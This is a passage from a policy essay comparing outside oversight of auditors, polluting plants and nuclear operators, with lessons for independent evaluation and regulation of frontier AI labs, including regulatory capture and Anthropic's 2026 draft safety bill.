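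The board had stopped firms from choosing their reviewers, but its staff could still hope to work for the firms they inspected. An agency that needs experienced people will always have some of this problem, because people get that experience at the firms. The leak also shows how much a sample check depends on secrecy, since a firm that knows which 50 audits will be inspected has little reason to worry about the others.

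### Better audits or a weaker inspector?

The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. According to the PCAOB, this share was 46% for all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, before falling to 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

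In its report on Deloitte, which had three deficient audits out of 64, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client misstated its finances. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates of a third and a twelfth shouldn't be applied to all audits.

The Big Four's inspection results improved suddenly during a political campaign against the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, asks whether the results reflect better audits or a more lenient regulator.

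Kramer calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and that there is about a 1 in 14,000 chance that the drop from 20% to 8% was luck. Firms can secretly challenge draft findings, first before the board and then before the SEC. The previous year's reports all had the same date, but these four were dated up to nine weeks apart, which makes Kramer suspect that some of the firms got findings removed. Ernst & Young improved most, from 28% to 5%. The board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of any decision about the firm.

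Kramer admits that this is speculation. The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years, and the firms had been improving before the new members arrived. Inspectors also found many faults elsewhere, including in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That doesn't quite answer Kramer, who suspects that the regulators went easy on the largest firms in particular. Because of the secrecy rules, outsiders can't tell whether they did, which is a serious defect in a body whose purpose is to reassure them.

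The board still exists, but its new leadership is changing it. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. In September two senior Republicans drafted a bill to exempt small, privately held brokers from strict audit requirements (Bramwell, 2026, *GOP Lawmakers Go to Bat for Small Investment Brokers*). On October 1 the board revised its plans for new standards after asking the public to comment on them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

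### An experiment in Gujarat

The history of American auditing can't isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor, because too much else changed in 2002. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left it unchanged for the rest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

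Under the old system, auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, far less than a proper one cost at most plants, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

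For two years, the plants in the experimental group had a different arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

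At the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, the plants' own auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

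The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the experimental group, so the improvement is unlikely to have come just from attracting better auditors. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and whether they reported it truthfully depended on their terms of work.

The plants also responded, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their most extreme readings are capped.

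Duflo and colleagues changed everything at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody rechecked their work, plants could still bribe them. Rechecking without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient.

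### What made outside checks informative

The evidence from both countries points to five features of a check. In the table, "checker" means the peer reviewer, the board's inspector or the environmental auditor.

| | Accountants' peer review | Oversight board | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the checker? | The firm under review | The board | The plant | Researchers, at random |
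| Who pays? | The firm under review | Public companies, through a fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Who rechecks? | The profession's own oversight body | The SEC can review disputed findings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges |
| What is published? | A grade and the main weaknesses | Faulty audits, but not quality-control problems fixed within a year | Nothing, though the regulator gets a report | Nothing, though the regulator gets a report |
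| What follows a bad finding? | Lost clients, but seldom a penalty | Repairs, lawsuits and sometimes a penalty | Seldom anything, because the regulator distrusted the reports | A risk of fines or closure for the plant |

No arrangement in the table is best in every row. Peer review did badly on assignment and payment but gave clients more information than the board did. The Gujarat experiment improved behaviour without publishing anything, so publication isn't always necessary. It seems to matter most where customers or courts have to act on a finding because no regulator will. Courts do act on the board's findings. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research finding that published deficiencies led to more lawsuits against auditors, apparently because they gave lawyers evidence of earlier failings.

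When a company chooses its AI evaluators, pays them and decides what they may publish, the arrangement has most of the weaknesses of the old ones, however expert the evaluators are. Copying the Gujarat reforms would help, but rechecking would be harder. Two teams measuring smoke from the same chimney can compare their numbers, but when competent auditors disagree about whether a company has valued its contracts fairly, a second opinion shows only that they disagree. Rechecking can still reveal whether the first auditor did the work, which would have caught many of the auditors in Gujarat.

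## Promoter, regulator and peer reviewer: who judged nuclear safety

Accountants' peer reviewers passed nearly every firm they examined. American nuclear operators also inspect one another, but their system has a much better reputation, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from it for groups of AI companies. The operators set up the system in 1979, after the country had relied for two decades on a single government agency both to promote nuclear power and to judge its safety.

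A promoter tries to get a technology built and used. A regulator sets the conditions for using it and can refuse permission. A peer reviewer does the same kind of work as the people under review and tells them where they fall short, usually without legal power over them. Letting one body both promote and regulate can make sense, since the people who develop a technology often know most about its dangers. But that body has to slow down its own project whenever it finds a safety problem. A peer reviewer who also promotes the industry has a milder conflict, because bad news about one member may hurt them all.

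### The agency that did both

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a better claim to unique competence than any frontier lab has today, partly because of the law. A 1946 act made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly, put the AEC in charge and kept much of the information secret. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors. It told the AEC to encourage these companies and protect the public from the hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, concludes that one agency couldn't do all three.

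The AEC's commissioners cared about safety, partly because an accident could have destroyed the industry. But they also worried about regulating too much. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year, a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts had reservations, but the AEC granted the construction permit.

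The conflict became more serious in the late 1960s, when companies ordered much larger reactors. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt, and in a large reactor it might get through the containment building meant to keep radioactive material in. Safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which would flood the fuel with fresh water. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

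The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It also issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. According to Walker and Wellock, it wanted to avoid a public debate that could delay new plants and threaten support for the fast breeder reactor, its favourite project. The AEC both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and these reasons came from its role as promoter.

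### Experts disagree in public

Two of the AEC's most damaging critics worked at a laboratory it funded. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose of radiation, and they later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC replied that they had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole population could never receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary.

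Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC, but in 1971 it proposed new design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. The AEC also wanted to reassure the public, and most plants were already releasing less than 3% of what the old rules allowed, so the proposal isn't good evidence that Gofman and Tamplin were right. But people outside the AEC had now seen qualified insiders contradict it.

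The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), formed in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the AEC's interim rules on reactor cooling "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts, but not its alarming language. The AEC opened public hearings in January 1972, hoping to settle the matter for all reactors at once. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the case for UCS, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups. UCS did the alliance's technical work.

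The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half. UCS could take part without having built a reactor, because it could question the people who had worked on the problem. The hearings showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim rules. According to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), critics also accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating staff who dissented. The AEC's engineering judgement held up better than its reputation, since the final rules changed the interim ones only in small but important ways.

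*Chain Reaction*, by the historian Brian Balogh, traces the rise of experts' authority after the Second World War and its decline in the 1970s. Balogh argues that open disagreement among experts allowed outsiders to take part in the debate. Once specialists' disputes moved from private to public, a citizens' group could quote one government scientist against another, and officials could no longer say that everyone who understood the subject agreed with them.

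This fits the cooling hearings well, but critics also needed a forum where they could use the disagreement. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued under a new environmental law, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to assess reactors' environmental effects for itself. The judges could decide this without knowing whether the plant was safe. Outsiders were also sometimes better informed than the AEC. When it chose an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for nuclear waste without a thorough study of the ground, the state geologist and other scientists objected, and they turned out to be right.

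James Schlesinger, an economist who became the AEC's chairman in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would now act as "a referee serving the public interest". He enlarged the regulatory staff, which had grown by only about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while its caseload grew by about 600%. Critics still distrusted the AEC, and Congress split it through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

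The split suited President Nixon and the industry as well as the critics. Nixon wanted faster licensing during an energy crisis, and the industry hoped an independent regulator would increase public confidence. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) quotes Daniel Ford of UCS complaining that the same people would stay in charge of safety. Ford had a point, since the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, but those staff no longer worked for an agency that could override them for the sake of its own reactor programme.

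### Did outside scrutiny make reactors safer?

Before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the AEC took an average of 14 months to decide on a construction permit. For applications made after it, the average was 33 months. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month once it was running. The estimate controls for the reactors' technology and age, and for economic and political conditions.

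Benson says that this does not prove cause and effect. The incidents were also minor, so they may not be a good guide to the risk of a meltdown. An earlier study by Cohen, which Benson summarises, found that licensing boards rejected or set aside 89 of the outsiders' 103 substantive objections. Yet reviews took about 11 months longer when someone had raised an objection about accidents, and Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the regulators' uncertainty about safety. The critics may have done more good by making the staff look again than by being right. The delays were also expensive, and the safety figures don't include that cost.

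On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling that experts had long argued about started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. Containment held, and very little radioactive material escaped. The AEC, the NRC and the industry had concentrated on big pipe breaks and given much less attention to small faults that confused operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lesson.

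### How nuclear peer review works

The presidential commission on the accident recommended strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The best description of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies.

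At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants joining for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching people work and testing operators on a simulator.

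INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grades from the public. Once a year, its president told the utilities' chief executives every site's grade at a private meeting. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The operators' mutual insurer, which covered damage to their own plants, could see INPO's grades and charged less for good ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to arrange equally good oversight or risk losing its cover. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire good inspectors. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, and each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned.

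The most famous case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO's inspectors found serious problems from 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters, sent more inspectors and met the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but didn't get a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

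Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation for why this worked. Rees, who conducted well over one hundred interviews, thinks utilities learned after Three Mile Island that one company's accident could ruin them all. Before it, each had behaved like an "independent barony", a phrase the oil spill commission quotes from the book. Afterwards, chief executives had a selfish reason to care how other companies ran their plants. Audit firms, by contrast, could often win clients when a competitor got a bad review. INPO also chose its own inspection teams, whereas an audit firm chose its reviewer.

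### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Operators improved after Three Mile Island. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil spill commission also reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year, and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates compared with the 1980s.

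However, the first figure, running time, overstates INPO's effect on safety, because it measures reliability, which is related to safety but isn't the same thing. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO regulates plants far better than the NRC, concedes that much of the improvement in the 1980s came from demand for electricity catching up with an oversupply of power plants. After the accident, the NRC also demanded better training for operators, placed at least two resident inspectors at each site and began to study operating data systematically. Peer review probably helped a good deal, but there was no group of American plants without INPO, so nobody can properly separate its effect from the others.

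INPO says secrecy lets plant staff speak freely. This is plausible, since an operator may hide a mistake that would end up in a newspaper. But the industry's own review in 1985 recommended naming the plants that needed special attention, and the utilities refused. The public has therefore had to trust grades it can't see, from a body whose directors are mostly chief executives of the companies it inspects. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had corroded nearly through part of the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC had recently put the plant in its top category. The public couldn't check whether INPO's peer review had done any better, because INPO's grades were confidential.

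INPO also relied on the regulator. INPO's inspectors complained about Peach Bottom for more than two years, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them. Those companies knew, however, that INPO could take serious problems to the NRC.

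Electric utilities have also tried policing themselves without a regulator. After fighting off government rules on coal ash, they relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also operates nuclear plants under both INPO and the NRC. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the utilities' good behaviour in nuclear power didn't come only from a sense of responsibility.

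### Japan before Fukushima

Japan had a specialist nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, including two doctors, two lawyers, two scientists and a journalist. The commission held 900 hours of hearings.

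The commission's report, in July 2012, called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO as "regulatory capture". Both had known that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power, but neither had made sure the plant was protected.

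In a passage that Rappler quotes, the commission traced the accident to organisations and rules "rather than issues relating to the competency of any specific individual". Even with better engineers, the regulator could still have found it hard to tell TEPCO to spend money. The form of regulation may also have discouraged people from thinking. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), in a ten-year review, describes a "homework style" in which the regulator set tasks and treated a plant as safe once its operator had completed them. Dangers that the tasks don't cover can then go unexamined. Parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace the regulator with a more independent one.

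### The American regulator since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" in the NRC's mission. The order required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, reduce its panel of outside safety experts to the legal minimum, and rewrite its rules by November 2026. The NRC also had to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, the kind of extrapolation Gofman and Tamplin had made.

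The order reasonably complains that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and that other ways of making electricity also carry risks, such as pollution. People blame a regulator for a nuclear accident, but seldom for illness caused by a coal plant that runs because a reactor wasn't built. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC can weigh the benefits of nuclear power without becoming another AEC, which ran its own reactor programme. But a regulator with a target for new plants and a fixed deadline will find it harder to say no, and the order cuts back the kind of expert panel whose doubts the AEC ignored in 1956.

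The NRC reorganised itself in February 2026. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials expected to finish the rules on time. POWER's *Executive Order 14300* describes the largest proposal, a 553-page document released on July 1 that would change how companies site, license, build and run reactors. Some supporters of faster approvals also worry about the NRC's capacity. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends abolishing mandatory hearings and giving key offices enough staff.

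The NRC also plans fewer inspections of existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the industry's own safety culture, and says that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But joining INPO is voluntary, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found in April that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later. Many start-ups are years from producing electricity, and insurers may eventually push them to join. For now, the NRC is relying more on peer review while most of these newcomers remain outside it.

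The order names AI among the industries that need nuclear power, and Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' claims about urgent energy needs have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear safety standards.

### Would peer review work for frontier labs?

Each frontier lab promotes its own models and judges whether they are safe to release, so it combines the roles that Congress separated in 1974. Peer review could partly separate these roles without the government first having to hire experts. Whether it would work depends on how closely the labs resemble nuclear operators.

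Frontier AI labs resemble nuclear utilities most in number. The United States has even fewer frontier labs than the 26 utilities whose chief executives met in INPO's private room, so the labs' leaders could easily meet in the same way. But they couldn't inspect labs in China, and new companies may not want to join a group with strict rules, as INPO has found.

It is more doubtful that AI labs share a common fate. A catastrophe would probably bring strict laws for every lab, which gives them all a reason to prevent one, but after a smaller accident a lab's rivals might gain customers. In the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by showing one in Pennsylvania how to run its plant better. AI labs sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. When the oil spill commission considered copying INPO, the official in charge of American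 offshore drilling raised the problem that companies may not want competitors to see confidential technology.

Nuclear operators also had a more mature science. They ran a small number of known designs for decades, so an experienced inspector could recognise good practice. A lab may release several new models between two of INPO's biennial visits, and experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. This seriously hinders grading the models, but is less of a problem for grading how a lab is run. INPO needed a few years to work out what to inspect, and it largely examines whether staff learn from mistakes and correct problems. Before the July attack, for example, warning signs at OpenAI didn't reach everyone who needed them. Visiting engineers from Anthropic or Google could look for that kind of failure without knowing how to make a model reliably safe.

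Labs could still ignore their peers more easily than nuclear operators could ignore INPO. They need neither a licence that a regulator can suspend nor insurance that depends on good grades, so a lab that disliked its peers' verdict could leave. American nuclear law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's private insurance covers, which Reddy argues gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a related system for AI, in which developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable up to a limit, even if they were not at fault. Such a law would give labs a better reason to inspect one another honestly. But insurers would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before they could set a price, and the public would bear any losses above the limit.

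## Regulatory capture, and how to tell it from expert advice

Japan's Fukushima commission accused a regulator of capture after three reactors had melted down, whereas in American AI policy people make the same accusation about laws that Congress hasn't passed. The accusation is hard to judge because regulators need advice from the people who build AI, and a company giving honest advice behaves much like one that wants to control its regulator. Both send experts to meet officials, explain the technology and suggest wording for the law.

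### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest, according to a definition that *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts from earlier research. A bad rule that officials write without industry influence is a mistake rather than capture, and a rule that serves the public isn't capture even if a company lobbied for it and makes money from it.

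Suppose an agency has to decide how long outside testers should have with a new model. It asks a lab how long it takes to test thoroughly whether the model can help with biological weapons, and the lab says six weeks. This is ordinary consultation. The lab then lobbies for a three-week limit, which is legal. If the agency agrees because its staff hope to work for the lab one day, and three weeks is too short, the lab has captured the agency on this point. If the lab instead says that it alone should decide how long the test lasts, it is bidding for jurisdiction.

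An open bid by companies to set their own rules is easier to resist than regulatory capture. When Eric Schmidt said in 2023 that the existing AI companies should set the boundaries, everyone could see what he wanted. A captured regulator still has its staff and legal powers, so the public may believe that it is checking the companies.

In the example, it is hard to know whether three weeks is too short, because somebody has to say what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

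### How industries influence their regulators

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Politics tends to favour the industry because its gains are concentrated. If a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives five companies $20 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly any customer will notice.

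It's less clear that this theory fits AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also warns that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, health-care providers and media companies, could try to sway an AI regulator. In Abbott's terms, these groups would be using the regulator to defend their jurisdictions.

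In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can control an agency by overloading it with information, without bribery or lies. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a draft rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore an important one. There is no limit on how much a company can send, so it can submit thousands of pages of technical material. The staff then spend their time answering it, and groups with small budgets give up trying to follow the argument. Companies can also withhold what the agency most needs to know.

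Cultural capture is subtler. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied financial regulation, argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. In AI, much of people's status comes from technical skill. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about executives who present "the builders" as people who understand AI too well to be afraid of it. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Claiming competence can therefore help a company even when nobody accepts that the company should make the decisions, because the claim moves the discussion to the questions the company knows most about.

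AI seems especially prone to these problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for help. The usual ways of getting expertise into government all have drawbacks. In a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that borrowing staff from companies raises worries about the revolving door between industry and government, while advisory councils depend on who sits on them.

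### A stricter standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss thought that people alleged capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they defined it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, an accuser has to:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict
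- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about

Most accusations of regulatory capture establish only part of the claim. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, many accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count suggests that the industry tries hard to influence governments, but it can't show what those governments would have done otherwise.

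Carpenter also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. Finding that an industry has influenced its regulator is therefore not enough reason to abolish the regulator. Carpenter used the term corrosive capture for cases where an industry gets rules weakened, which Stigler's account of barriers to competition doesn't cover well.

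### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six sets of people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four from European and British think tanks. They did not contact anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and said which of them mattered most in AI.

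| Form of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or appointments | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical skill or social standing | 7 |
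| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for officials and candidates | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Wagner's mechanism came last in this table, probably because there were hardly any AI rules to comment on. The one expert who raised it mentioned the many industry comments on a voluntary government framework.

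Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of these three said that AI developers weren't trying to build barriers to competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now. By September 2026, Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

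The table is useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. The researchers found interviewees through searches, expert lists and personal referrals, and the list they showed them may have prompted some answers. An expert who mentions lobbying may have seen it or only read about it. Wei and colleagues reply that the field was small and that, in other interview studies, interviews beyond a similar number added nothing new. This is reasonable, but the study included no lab employees, so it provides little evidence of what the companies intended, which Carpenter and Moss would want to know.

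### How safety frameworks became legal duties

Agenda-setting is easiest to see in the history of the labs' safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments they would write such frameworks, and twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the commitments in them. Stelling and colleagues noted that new laws were increasingly building the frameworks into reporting requirements.

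Anthropic supported several of those laws and, according to Amodei, helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California and New York now require large developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, and California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. Each developer still writes its own framework, so the law holds it to a standard it chose.

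One of Wei and colleagues' experts anticipated this in 2024, saying that the companies' announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said a large company may have a selfish reason to want the law to copy what it already does, because compliance then costs it little extra while its competitors have to catch up. Even so, the labs' existing practice is a reasonable starting point for the law, as long as someone other than the labs can later change the standard.

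### Anthropic's three proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's company asked for laws that went beyond disclosure. Its framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the one in the European Union's AI Act and is a tenth of the one in California's law. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. The government could block a dangerous model, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Federal law would override state law on these matters only if it were at least as strong as the framework.

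The size thresholds exempt most start-ups, so the framework doesn't look much like Stigler's airline board. It could still favour the largest labs over medium-sized ones. Suppose complying cost $25 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%. But almost any safety rule has this effect, and the alternative is to let medium-sized companies release dangerous models.

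On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

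Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had complained that an earlier version of that bill did too little. Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the model might harm people if it stayed available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and many state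 laws would lapse. Hashim did, however, think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also said that the damage threshold came from California law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that some AI mistakes can't be undone. He wants government to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

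Anthropic has reason to fear government abuse. Quartz reported in June that the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused some military uses of its models. Mowshowitz adds that officials had already forced it, in an improvised way, to take down a model, Fable 5. A right of appeal to a court would deal with much of this problem while still letting the government act before winning its case. In December, Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the legislative text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

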